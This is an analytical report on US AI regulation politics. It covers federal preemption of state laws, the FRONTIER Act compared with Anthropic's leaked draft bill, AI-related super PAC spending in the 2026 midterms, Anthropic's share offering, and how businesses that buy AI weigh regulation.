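A company that dislikes regulation can oppose a federal law as long as the alternative is no law at all. Once states start passing their own laws, a federal law may be worth accepting. Complying with one set of rules costs less than complying with several, and a federal law can override stricter state laws through preemption.

Suppose existing state laws cost an AI developer $12 million a year, and a federal law with tougher audits would replace them at a cost of $20 million. If the states were going to do nothing more, the developer would oppose the federal law. But if there is an even chance that some state will soon require evaluations costing another $30 million a year, leaving the states free has an expected cost of $27 million, and the developer should prefer the federal law. It should even accept a stricter one costing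 up to $27 million, provided the law also stops states from adding evaluations later.

The frontier-AI laws of California, New York and Illinois are so similar that replacing them with a single national law would save a developer little. Preemption would help developers mainly by blocking stricter laws that states have not yet passed, such as Massachusetts's proposal for evaluators.

### Chemicals and food labels in 2016

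Chemical makers had little reason to complain about the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976. It let about 62,000 existing chemicals stay on the market without review, and it allowed the EPA to restrict a chemical only by the least burdensome method that would work. In 1991 a federal appeals court struck down most of the agency's asbestos ban, partly because it didn't meet that requirement.

States then began to act on their own. Several restricted flame retardants or banned bisphenol A, a plastics ingredient, from baby bottles. California and Washington set up broader programmes on chemicals in consumer products. In 2009 the American Chemistry Council, the industry's main trade association, called on Congress to modernise the federal law.

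The resulting Lautenberg Act passed the House 403–12 and became law in June 2016. It gave the EPA the power to order tests, and required the agency to review new chemicals before they went on sale and to judge whether a chemical was dangerous without considering the cost of restricting it. In return, states lost some of their power to restrict chemicals. A state generally could not add a restriction on a particular chemical while the EPA was evaluating it as a high priority, or after the agency had regulated it or found that it posed no unreasonable risk. Restrictions that states had adopted before late April 2016 remained in force.

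Campaigners split over this bargain more than chemical companies did. The Environmental Defense Fund backed the act, while the Environmental Working Group opposed it, partly because states would lose authority. Seventh Generation, which sells plant-based cleaning products, had pressed for a stronger law. It had less to fear from strict rules than companies that relied on the chemicals being regulated.

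The food industry divided more openly over labels for genetically modified ingredients. Food and seed companies had spent tens of millions of dollars to defeat ballot measures requiring labels in California, Washington and Oregon. Then Vermont, with about 625,000 people, passed a law requiring labels from July 2016. The industry's trade association sued but failed to get the law suspended, and in 2015 the House passed a bill that would have cancelled state labelling laws and made labels voluntary.

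In January 2016, Campbell Soup broke with other food companies by endorsing mandatory national labels for genetically modified ingredients, and said it would leave groups that were fighting them. It still wanted a single federal rule, and complained that Vermont's law would cover its plain SpaghettiOs but not the ones with meatballs, because a different federal agency regulates meat. In March, the bill for voluntary labeling failed in the Senate. General Mills, Mars, Kellogg and ConAgra soon announced that they would label products nationwide, because making separate packages for one small state was too expensive.

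Congress reached a compromise that July. Companies had to disclose genetically modified ingredients, but they could use a code that shoppers scanned by phone, and the law set no fines. Organic producers, whose standards already forbade such ingredients, won the right to call their food "non-GMO" without further proof. The Organic Trade Association supported the compromise, and the soap maker Dr. Bronner's resigned from the association in protest.

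Vermont's labeling law lost its force as soon as the president signed the federal one, but federal labels became compulsory only in January 2022. The industry had accepted compulsory labels in principle, and in return it avoided them for more than five years. The chemicals law limited state power mainly where the federal agency was acting, so companies were less likely to get a similar period with neither state nor federal rules.

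### The 2025 moratorium

The first big attempt to preempt state AI laws came in May 2025, when the House passed, by one vote, a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of them for ten years. Congress had no federal safety standard to put in their place.

The *Financial Times* reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to keep the moratorium. OpenAI had suggested in March that developers who cooperated voluntarily with the federal government should get relief from state rules. In a June article in *The New York Times*, Amodei called the moratorium too blunt and asked for a federal transparency standard instead.

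Senators tried to save the ban by tying it to broadband funding and shortening it to five years, with exceptions for matters such as child safety. The compromise collapsed, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban. That autumn, supporters tried to attach preemption to the annual defence bill, but failed again. In December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot by itself cancel a state law.

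### What Congress offered in 2026

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that did offer something in return. LawAI, a legal research group, says Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption. Trahan wrote that the announcement of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her to support the bill.

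State action probably affected the timing too. The draft came soon after the Illinois legislature passed its audit law, and IAPP's *A view from DC* says this was probably no coincidence.

The draft Great American AI Act went further than Illinois on audits. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), large developers would have had to hire "independent verification organizations" that a federal centre licensed and supervised. These organisations would have checked whether a developer obeyed the law and whether its safety measures were adequate. IAPP reports that audits would have taken place twice a year and that the auditors would have been shielded from liability. The draft would have given developers three years of preemption.

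The draft drew objections from opposite sides. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that Chip Roy, a conservative Republican representative, called preemption a "non-starter". A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

OpenAI and Anthropic both published federal proposals that month. OpenAI's appeared on June 2, the same week Altman met congressional leaders (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). Anthropic's followed on June 10 and asked for government power to block dangerous models. *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (Rozen, 2026) reports that the company wanted Congress to leave state laws alone unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks. According to Quartz (2026), that law would have to be at least as rigorous as Anthropic's own proposal.

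Anthropic had its own reasons for acting then. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* notes that the company was preparing to go public and fighting the Pentagon in court. Congress was also negotiating a deal to preempt state AI laws in exchange for online safety legislation. That deal would have given up the states' main bargaining chip without creating any federal rule on catastrophic risk.

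### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It keeps the licensed auditors but removes the three-year limit on preemption. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Obernolte's office, Democratic co-sponsor Scott Peters praised the bill's uniform standards as an alternative to a fifty-state patchwork of laws.

The bill sorts AI developers into tiers by revenue and spending, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office. A large developer is one that had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. A very large one had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. The spending test would cover a well-funded lab with few customers, which the $500 million revenue threshold in state laws might miss.

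The bill would require every large developer to have a yearly compliance audit. Very large developers would also need a licensed organisation to judge, at least every six months, whether their precautions were adequate. The bill defines adequate precautions as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is a much broader test than whether a company has kept its own promises.

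States could no longer impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure, outside assessment or incident reporting related to catastrophic risk. The sponsors' summary lists SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as targets, so the word "new" does not appear to exempt laws already in force. States could still protect children, regulate businesses that use AI, and apply general laws that do not single out AI developers, including ordinary negligence law.

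States could no longer write their own AI safety laws, but in return their attorneys general would share in enforcing the national one. They could receive developers' reports and sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. Because the penalties would build up daily, a state could end up enforcing a tougher law than its own.

The timing resembles that of the food-labelling law. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would give large developers a year from enactment to publish a safety framework and get their first audit. Very large developers would not need a licensed assessor until a year after the government had licensed one with room for clients. The preemption clause has no such delay. Developers would have to publish a report with each new model from the start, but some other state duties could end well before their federal replacements began.

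Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected to the preemption and to the lack of any route for whistleblowers to report violations. The June draft had a section on whistleblowers.

The FRONTIER Act would also preempt the Massachusetts evaluators if that state's legislature approved them. OpenAI opposes those evaluators but supports the federal bill's audits. That fits the bargain in the worked example, since OpenAI would be accepting a fairly demanding federal rule in exchange for removing a state rule that requires more frequent checks. It also fits OpenAI's stated preference for federal technical reviews.

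### The Senate talks

Senators were meanwhile negotiating a separate bill in bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee. In September OpenAI was the most supportive of these talks, according to *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026). Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups were sceptical and said the talks risked letting the industry police itself.

By about late October, Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar had nearly agreed on a bill on the risks of advanced AI. Disagreements with Anthropic then put it on hold, according to a Punchbowl report relayed in Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill* (2026). The headline does not identify the disagreements. Anthropic's September complaint suggests that it thought the Senate's terms were too weak, but its own draft bill,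 which leaked in the same month as the Punchbowl report, makes that less certain.

### Anthropic's draft compared with the FRONTIER Act

*Politico* published Anthropic's draft on October 16. Like the FRONTIER Act, the draft would have required outside evaluators to assess developers' models and practices, but it would have given the government much less control over evaluators and developers.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's leaked draft |
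|---|---|---|
| Auditors | The Commerce Department licenses assessors of the largest developers and can remove their licences | Evaluators register with Commerce and certify themselves |
| Blocking power | Commerce can suspend a model first, subject to a hearing and later court review | Commerce must first persuade a federal court |
| Preemption | State rules on disclosure, outside assessment and incident reporting, with no expiry date | The same subjects, plus state action to suspend a model over catastrophic risk |
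| Later revision | Commerce sets minimum requirements and reviews them yearly | Only Congress can strengthen the rules |

Under both bills, the developer chooses and pays its auditor, so auditors that find few problems may win more business. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, whom Hashim quotes, warned that under Anthropic's draft, auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available" at the lowest price.

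The FRONTIER Act reduces this problem but does not remove it. An assessor would have to show that it was independent of the industry and get its methods approved. It would lose its licence if models it had verified proved inadequately protected, unless it had reported the weakness and the developer had failed to act. The risk of losing its licence matters because the bill also makes licensed assessors almost immune from lawsuits over catastrophes.

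Under the FRONTIER Act, an assessor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then suspend the model for up to 45 days, without warning if the danger was too urgent to give one. The developer could ask for a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding.

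Anthropic's draft also gave evaluators 72 hours to report an imminent risk, as Stanciuc notes. But it then required the Commerce Department to make its own case to a federal judge, who would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluator. It also required the judge to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode objected that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model in use.

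The important difference is whether the model keeps running while the company and the government argue. At Anthropic's August 2026 revenue of roughly $180 million a day, a mistaken 45-day suspension of even one popular model could cost the company hundreds of millions of dollars. Holding a court hearing first would protect it from that loss, but if the government were right about the danger, the public would be exposed to it during the delay.

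Fines alone might not make a developer obey an order under the FRONTIER Act. The maximum fine is $10 million per violation per day, and a model earning a tenth of Anthropic's revenue would bring in more than that each day. This may be why the bill also allows courts to order compliance and makes deliberate violation a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison.

The FRONTIER Act would also limit the government. Its emergency orders would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Either bill would give some protection to a developer that feared arbitrary treatment, as Anthropic had reason to after the June order against two of its models.

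Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act would preempt much the same state safety laws and leave child-protection laws in place. Hashim reports that Anthropic's draft would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin argued that this would probably make it harder for a court to block or restrict a frontier model than it is under existing law.

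The draft also conflicted with Anthropic's support for the Massachusetts evaluators, since it would have preempted state rules on third-party evaluation.

Preemption makes it more important that a federal agency can update the rules, because states can no longer respond when the technology changes. King, a researcher at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, supports the FRONTIER Act partly because it licenses auditors to judge each developer's precautions instead of writing technical standards into law. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department could never have set standards for evaluators or defined what made a model safe enough.

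The FRONTIER Act is less flexible about which companies it covers. The Commerce Department could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. If better methods let developers build dangerous models with less than 10^26 operations, Congress would have to change the law to cover them.

### The criticism and Anthropic's reply

Hashim said the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in some ways, including its provisions on company security, models that escape containment and the automation of AI research. But he still concluded that Anthropic's business interests had outweighed its safety concerns.

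Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics in a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He said the company had turned its June framework into legislative language for a few congressional offices, and that the draft did not include everything the company wanted. He also said that preemption should be "narrow, even scalpel-like", and that Congress should override state safety laws only with a very strong national standard.

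Cimino promised to revise the preemption clause to make clear that states kept a role in setting standards for independent evaluators and in regulating a lab's capacity to shut down a model. That would help reconcile the draft with Anthropic's support for the Massachusetts evaluators. But the promise, as worded, covers a lab's ability to shut down its model and does not guarantee that a state court could order it to do so.

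Cimino said a court should be able to block a model quickly in an emergency, as courts can with urgent workplace dangers. He also wanted safeguards against abuse of that power. Mowshowitz replied that workplace accidents are ordinary dangers, while a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo. He thought the government should be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards.

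Critics had also complained that the draft set its thresholds for a catastrophe too high. Cimino answered that the figures came from California law. This is a fair defence against the charge that the draft was weaker than its rival, the FRONTIER Act, which uses the same figures.

His defence of the blocking clause is less convincing. The draft adopted the one option in Anthropic's June framework that made the government go to court every time. It also relied on self-certification, whereas the framework had included measures to keep evaluators independent.

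In December Amodei said that he had not read the draft and that his team had gone beyond its intended task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). The text is therefore better evidence of what Anthropic's lobbyists thought the company could accept than of what he wants. Cimino had defended the role of the courts after the leak, so the part about the courts was probably not a drafting mistake.

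### After the midterms

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January. Their leaders have called for AI legislation, but President Trump has dismissed those calls (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). On November 30, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei published five principles for a federal law, arguing that large technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves. Terry (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that his proposals had been poorly received outside Anthropic.

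LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the election could lead to a federal standard but won't end the patchwork of state laws.

Few large developers now argue against a federal law. OpenAI and Anthropic have both asked for one, and Google and Meta have proposed lighter forms of government involvement. OpenAI and Anthropic are closer on preempting state laws than they sound in public, since Anthropic's draft would have overridden the same state safety laws as the bill whose audits OpenAI backs. They disagree more about what authority the federal government should have after preemption, and how much of that authority Congress must secure before agreeing to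 it.

Without a federal law, OpenAI and Google remain exposed to a Massachusetts rule that they dislike and Anthropic supports. Anthropic therefore has less to lose from delay, which may help explain why it was less eager than OpenAI for the Senate to reach a deal.

Companies' responses to a bill modelled on the chemicals law could reveal more about their motives. The bill would preempt a state duty only when the matching federal duty took effect, and would restore the state's power if the federal agency stopped enforcing that federal duty. A company that mainly wanted uniform rules would lose little, while one that wanted to escape regulation would have reason to oppose the bill.

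## Which rules do investors back, and with what money?

Investors have paid for much of the campaign for a single national AI law. The founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz gave $50 million to a super PAC network that supports federal rules that override state ones, and OpenAI's president and his wife gave half as much. Investors don't have to comply with safety rules, so their interest in those rules depends on which companies they own stakes in.

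### How holdings shape an investor's interest

A venture fund buys stakes in many young companies, expecting most to fail and a few to earn enough to cover the losses. Suppose a fund owns shares in 100 start-ups, and each stake has a 1% chance of becoming worth $1 billion. A safety rule that applies only above $500 million in revenue costs these companies nothing today. But if the rule would cut the value of each successful stake by 5%, the fund's expected loss is $50 million. A revenue threshold therefore protects start-ups better than their investors, whose profits come from the companies that outgrow it. Venture funds also have reason to defend open-weight models, because their companies can build on them without paying a large lab.

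A large shareholder in one lab receives only its share of the lab's gains. If the shareholder also develops AI, a rule's cost to its own business usually matters more. If it owned 14% of the lab, a rule that cost its own business $1 billion would have to add more than $7 billion to the lab's value for the shareholder to gain overall.

Pension funds and index funds own shares in almost every listed company, including the banks and insurers that an AI accident might harm. Suppose a rule costs AI developers $2 billion and saves other companies $5 billion in expected losses. A fund that owns 5% of each company gains $150 million, while an investor who owns only the developers loses money. But the fund ignores harm to people and companies outside its portfolio, and it profits when AI companies grow quickly.

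### Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator

Y Combinator, which takes small stakes in hundreds of start-ups a year, organised a letter against California's SB 1047 in June 2024. More than 100 start-ups signed it, arguing that the law should punish people who misuse a model rather than the company that developed it. Andreessen Horowitz's chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, wrote to Senator Wiener that the bill's thresholds were arbitrary and would burden start-ups.

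Wiener replied in an open letter that both firms had misdescribed the bill, which covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. He was right that few start-ups would have had to comply. The investors had a better argument that start-ups would lose free access to Meta's models if liability led Meta to stop releasing them. Andreessen Horowitz also had a financial reason to defend open models, because in 2023 it had led a large investment in Mistral, which develops them.

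Andreessen Horowitz also criticised SB 53, the much milder law that followed. Collin McCune, its head of government affairs, said the law made some thoughtful allowances for start-ups but was wrong to regulate how companies develop AI, which risked entrenching the largest ones. A fund that hopes to own the next large developer would worry about this despite the law's $500 million threshold. The firm also supported the failed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, according to Fast Company Middle East.

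Y Combinator has supported regulation that restrains large companies. In 2025 it urged the Trump administration to back the EU's Digital Markets Act, which restricts the biggest online platforms, and asked a US court to impose strong remedies on Google for monopolising search. This record is more consistent with the interests of the companies it invests in than with a general dislike of regulation.

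Andreessen Horowitz says it speaks for "little tech", but it also owns shares in OpenAI and xAI. In November 2024 its founders joined Microsoft's leaders in a statement asking governments to regulate AI only where the benefits outweighed the costs. An investor with stakes in both small and large AI companies gains little from a rule that shifts business between them, so it has reason to oppose most rules that raise their costs.

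### Amazon and Google as Anthropic shareholders

Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by the end of 2024. *The New York Times* reported in March 2025, based on court filings, that Google owned 14% of Anthropic but had no voting rights or board seat. Despite its stake, Google opposed the Massachusetts evaluators that Anthropic supports, while Amazon took no public side. In 2025, lobbyists for Amazon and Google were reportedly urging the Senate to keep the moratorium that Anthropic's chief executive opposed.

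Google's opposition makes sense because the company would pay the full cost of evaluating its own models but receive only a fraction of any gain to Anthropic. Amazon sided with Anthropic on the GAIN AI Act, according to *The Wall Street Journal*, but both companies stood to gain as chip buyers.

Similarly, Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after the lab's restructuring in October 2025, but it stayed out of the state disputes in which OpenAI took sides. A stake in a lab is therefore a poor predictor of an investor's position when the investor has a competing business.

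### Pension funds, index funds and shareholder votes

Norway's sovereign wealth fund is the best example of a diversified investor asking for regulation. It owns on average about 1.5% of the world's listed companies. In August 2023 it published its expectations of companies that use AI and called for a comprehensive regulatory framework.

Shareholders have mostly asked companies for disclosure instead. In 2024 the AFL-CIO, the main US federation of trade unions, proposed that Apple report on its use of AI and any ethical guidelines it followed. The Norwegian fund and the British manager Legal & General backed the proposal, which won 37.5% of the vote. A similar proposal at Netflix won about 43%. These votes are only indirect evidence of how investors view binding rules, since a shareholder may prefer a voluntary report to a law. The AFL-CIO was concerned about workers' jobs as well as investment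 returns.

The largest index-fund managers have rarely acted as the theory suggests. In the year to June 2024, Vanguard supported none of the roughly 400 environmental and social proposals it considered at US companies, and BlackRock supported about 4% of those it voted on worldwide. A manager pays for its own campaign, while every other investor shares the benefit. Republican officials had also attacked both firms for pursuing political aims. Mark Zuckerberg owns 13% of Meta but controls 61% of the votes, according to *Fortune*, so he could outvote all the other shareholders combined.

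### Who paid for the 2026 campaigns

Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC network, began in August 2025. Its first filing with the Federal Election Commission, *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), lists $50.3 million in receipts. Andreessen Horowitz's management company gave half of that on behalf of Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife, Anna, gave nearly all the rest. Perplexity, an AI search company, gave $100,000. Andreessen and Horowitz gave another $25 million in February 2026, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a tracker built on official filings.

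By April the network claimed to have raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), but its lead committee's filings show $75.1 million for the whole election cycle. Some of the difference may be in its nonprofit arm, Build American AI. NOTUS explains that such nonprofits can run advertisements about a candidate's record on AI without naming their donors, as long as they avoid phrases such as "vote for".

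Former Democratic congressman Brad Carson helped start a rival network, Public First, to support candidates who favour regulation. It has a super PAC for each party and a nonprofit, Public First Action. Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million in February 2026, saying it did not want to "sit on the sidelines", according to the public radio station WYSU (2026). The company announced another $20 million in July.

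*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from using the company's $40 million on elections, so that figure doesn't measure Anthropic's election spending. The nonprofit still supplied about $23 million of the $29 million that the two party super PACs had raised by the end of September, according to filings collected in Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* and *Defending Our Values PAC*.

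Public First Action said in June that it had raised $80 million, four times what Anthropic had given by then (Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026), so other donors could have paid for all the election work. Anthropic's gift would still have helped that work indirectly if it covered other costs those donors would otherwise have paid. Dario Amodei also gave $1 million of his own money to the network's lead super PAC, according to Transformer's *Public First*.

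Meta concentrated on the states, putting $65 million into committees for state candidates, chiefly the American Technology Excellence Project and a separate one for California, which it launched to counter what it considered a flood of burdensome AI bills (AllSides, *Meta drops $65 million into super PACs to boost tech-friendly state candidates*, 2026). One Meta-backed committee spent more than $1.2 million on state primaries in Texas, where Meta has data centres (The Texas Tribune, 2026). By mid-October Meta had received a $25 million refund (Anastasakos, *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn*, 2026).

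Google, Meta and other technology interests supplied at least 20% of all contributions to outside groups in California legislative races, according to CalMatters' *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* (2026).

### The race against Alex Bores

The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who co-wrote the RAISE Act and ran for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million opposing him, and Public First's Democratic arm spent $15.0 million supporting him. Early attack ads focused on his former job at the software company Palantir and the company's work for immigration authorities, although Palantir's co-founder Joe Lonsdale backed Leading the Future.

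Bores lost the Democratic primary in June to Micah Lasher, who won 39% of the vote. Leading the Future had targeted Bores, but Lasher promised to pursue the same agenda on AI, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*. The group's money may not have decided the result, since observers already expected Lasher to win and former mayor Michael Bloomberg had contributed $10 million to help him.

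Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians. Leading the Future wanted legislators who promoted regulation without the industry's input to expect an attack, while Public First wanted them to expect help. Carson called the defeat tactical but claimed a "strategic victory" for the safety movement, according to a news report republished by Encode. He said pressure from his network had led OpenAI to distance itself from Leading the Future.

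### The November results

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 congressional seats over the whole cycle, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). In the closest races, most of the Republicans backed by either camp lost. The table shows some of the networks' larger bets and closer races.

| Network | Candidate | Amount | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
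| Leading the Future | Against Alex Bores (D), New York | $8.2 million | Bores lost the primary |
| Leading the Future | For Darline Graham (R), South Carolina Senate | $5.2 million | Lost in November |
| Leading the Future | For Laurie Buckhout (R), North Carolina | $0.5 million | Lost in November |
| Public First | For Alex Bores (D), New York | $15.0 million | Lost the primary |
| Public First | For Rhett Marques (R), Alabama | $1.0 million | Lost in November |
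| Public First | Against Gabe Evans (R), Colorado | $0.6 million | Evans lost in November |
| Public First | For Pete Ricketts (R), Nebraska Senate | $0.3 million | Won in November |

Graham's Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". But Democrats did well across the country, so a Republican's defeat is weak evidence of whether AI money helped or hurt.

The networks' success rates are no more informative. By July, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future supported had won their primaries, according to a CNBC report republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) finds that AI and cryptocurrency super PACs won every race in which their candidate was the clear favourite, but most of the money they spent on competitive races went to losing candidates. Supporting a likely winner can still buy goodwill, even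 if it doesn't change the result.

### What the spending reveals

Meta took no public side on SB 53, RAISE or the Illinois audit law, but its $65 million shows that it had a strong interest in state regulation in general.

Leading the Future publicly asks for a national framework, but it spent all $8.2 million of its opposition money against Bores and none against Republicans or sitting congressional Democrats. Deterring state legislators who write AI laws was therefore a high priority. Brockman's role is awkward for OpenAI, which expressed support for RAISE when Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025. The network chose Bores as a target in November 2025, when the bill still banned the release of dangerous models, and kept attacking him after the ban was removed.

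Spending also shows that neither camp depends on one party. Leading the Future spent $18.8 million supporting Republicans and $10.6 million supporting Democrats. Excluding the Bores race, Public First spent more through its Republican arm than through its Democratic one.

The sums look large by political standards but are small for the donors. Anthropic's $40 million was about five hours of its revenue in August 2026, and Andreessen Horowitz announced $15 billion of new funds that January. Donations that a donor can easily afford show which side it prefers, but not whether it would accept a serious loss to support that side.

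### Anthropic's share offering

Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, when investors bought about $81 billion of its shares. The Associated Press reported that the first day's trading valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion.

The offering gave Anthropic's statements more legal weight because, under US securities law, investors can sue a company over materially false statements in its offering documents, usually without proving that it meant to deceive them. In an amended filing on November 10, Anthropic said that, based on its expectations for future models, it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress.

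The offering may not have caused that disclosure. Five days earlier METR, an independent evaluator, had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR also said the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. Although investors could sue over the company's disclosure, the public still could not check the redacted evidence.

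Listed companies must also describe any material effect of government regulation on their spending, earnings and competitive position. This could make it harder for Anthropic to tell legislators that a rule is affordable while telling shareholders that it is ruinous. But the offering does not oblige Anthropic to report its political donations to shareholders, because Congress has repeatedly blocked the Securities and Exchange Commission from requiring companies to do so.

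With a public share price, Anthropic's managers and employees have a more visible reason to fear a blocked launch. At the first-day valuation, a 1% fall in the shares would cost shareholders $17.5 billion, far more than the revenue the company would probably lose if one model were suspended for 45 days. The company had also promised about $895 billion in future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure, according to *Fortune*, so it needs its revenue to keep growing.

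Anthropic's legal form works slightly in the other direction, because it is a public benefit corporation, and its directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose. Delaware law lets shareholders sue to enforce that balance if they own at least 2% of the company or, once it is listed, at least $2 million of its shares. At the first-day valuation, 2% of Anthropic was worth about $35 billion, so the listing made it possible for many more investors to sue. Winning would still be hard, because the law gives directors wide discretion.

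So far, the timing doesn't show that the offering weakened Anthropic's support for regulation. Its lobbyists circulated the weak draft bill before the listing, and Amodei again called for binding federal rules 11 days after it. The company may have softened the draft with future shareholders in mind, but its disputes with the government also gave it a reason to want courts involved. The Massachusetts rule on evaluators would be a better test, because Anthropic would have to keep supporting a rule that could delay its launches while shareholders watched its share price.

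## What do the businesses that buy AI want?

Most of the revenue that AI investors are counting on has to come from other businesses, such as banks, hospitals and employers. Regulation can both help and hurt these deployers. A rule that makes a developer test its product and explain its limits helps them because they usually can't do that work themselves. But the developer may raise its prices to cover the cost, or release the product later.

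### Who should do the work, and who pays

Suppose 1,000 employers use the same program to rank job applicants, and testing it for bias costs $200,000. If the maker tests the program once and passes on the full cost, each employer pays $200 instead of the $200,000 it would pay to run its own test. Employers should therefore want the maker to do any work that is the same for every customer. But the maker can't do all the work, because a program that is fair on national data may still be unfair to one company's applicants, and only the employer can have someone check the rankings before it rejects anyone.

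Safety rules for frontier models should barely affect what customers pay. If evaluations cost Anthropic $30 million a year, that would be less than 0.05% of its revenue at the August 2026 rate. A bank spending $10 million a year on Anthropic's models would pay under $5,000 more. The bank could lose far more if the government suspended a model that its software depended on. Buyers therefore have little reason to oppose an audit requirement, but good reason to worry about a sudden suspension.

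Contracts can shift the cost again. If the law makes the developer liable for harm, the developer can charge customers more or require them to indemnify it, meaning repay what it loses in court. If the law makes the customer liable, a large bank may persuade the developer to accept part of the risk, but a small employer usually has to accept the standard terms. Vipra and Korinek warned that the few producers of the most advanced models could extend their market power to the businesses that build on those models. Buyers with little bargaining power therefore depend more on whom the law makes liable, and on whether it lets the seller pass that liability to them by contract.

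### Customers who lobbied beside the banks

Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the price of fuel. An airline can use one to fix its fuel costs in advance. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress planned to move much of this trading onto regulated exchanges and to require collateral. It mainly targeted the banks that dominated the market, but their customers expected to pay too. A 2010 Business Roundtable survey of large companies estimated that a 3% collateral requirement would tie up $33.1 billion, or about $269 million per company.

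The US Chamber of Commerce organised these customers into a coalition that included Ford, Boeing and Apple, according to *Leveraged Interests* (Pagliari and Young, 2014). In an April 2010 letter to two Senate committee chairmen, the Coalition for Derivatives End-Users (2010) said it could not support the reform without a "strong and clear exemption for all end-users".

The crisis had ruined the banks' reputation, so they began to argue on their customers' behalf. Their trade association told Congress that it was also defending the thousands of American companies that used derivatives to manage risk. Barney Frank, who was steering the bill through the House, accused the banks of taking those companies "in effect as hostages". Gary Gensler, the chief derivatives regulator, said a few big banks had misled the companies. He argued that the banks wanted to keep trades off exchanges because they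 knew more about prices than their customers did.

The final law, the Dodd-Frank Act, exempted non-financial companies that were hedging ordinary business risks. Congress expressly excluded banks and other financial firms, as The Fiscal Times' *Business Groups Seek Swaps Exemption* (2011) notes. Banks still benefited because they could keep trading privately with exempt customers, but their trades with each other were not exempt. Governments can therefore weaken an alliance between an industry and its customers by exempting the customers.

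Some customers wanted stricter rules. Farm groups and food and energy companies campaigned for tighter control of commodity trading. They used derivatives too, but thought speculation was distorting the prices they depended on.

In a wider study of 20,235 responses to 562 government consultations, Pagliari and Young found that 48% of business responses on financial rules came from companies the rule did not directly target, compared with 16% in telecoms. They attribute the difference to credit, which almost every business needs. If businesses come to depend on AI as they do on credit, more of them may get involved in disputes over it. These figures don't show which side the companies took, though. In a later article, *Capital United*, Young and Pagliari call it "relatively rare" for one industry to support another in a regulatory fight.

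### How opposition to carbon rules spread

Opposition to climate policy did spread well beyond the regulated industries. Cory, Lerner and Osgood (2020), in *Supply Chain Linkages and the Extended Carbon Coalition*, identified more than 80 US coalitions on climate policy, with over 13,000 members in total. Twenty-seven of the coalitions opposed climate action. Most of the opponents did no business in the industries that emit the most carbon or use the most electricity.

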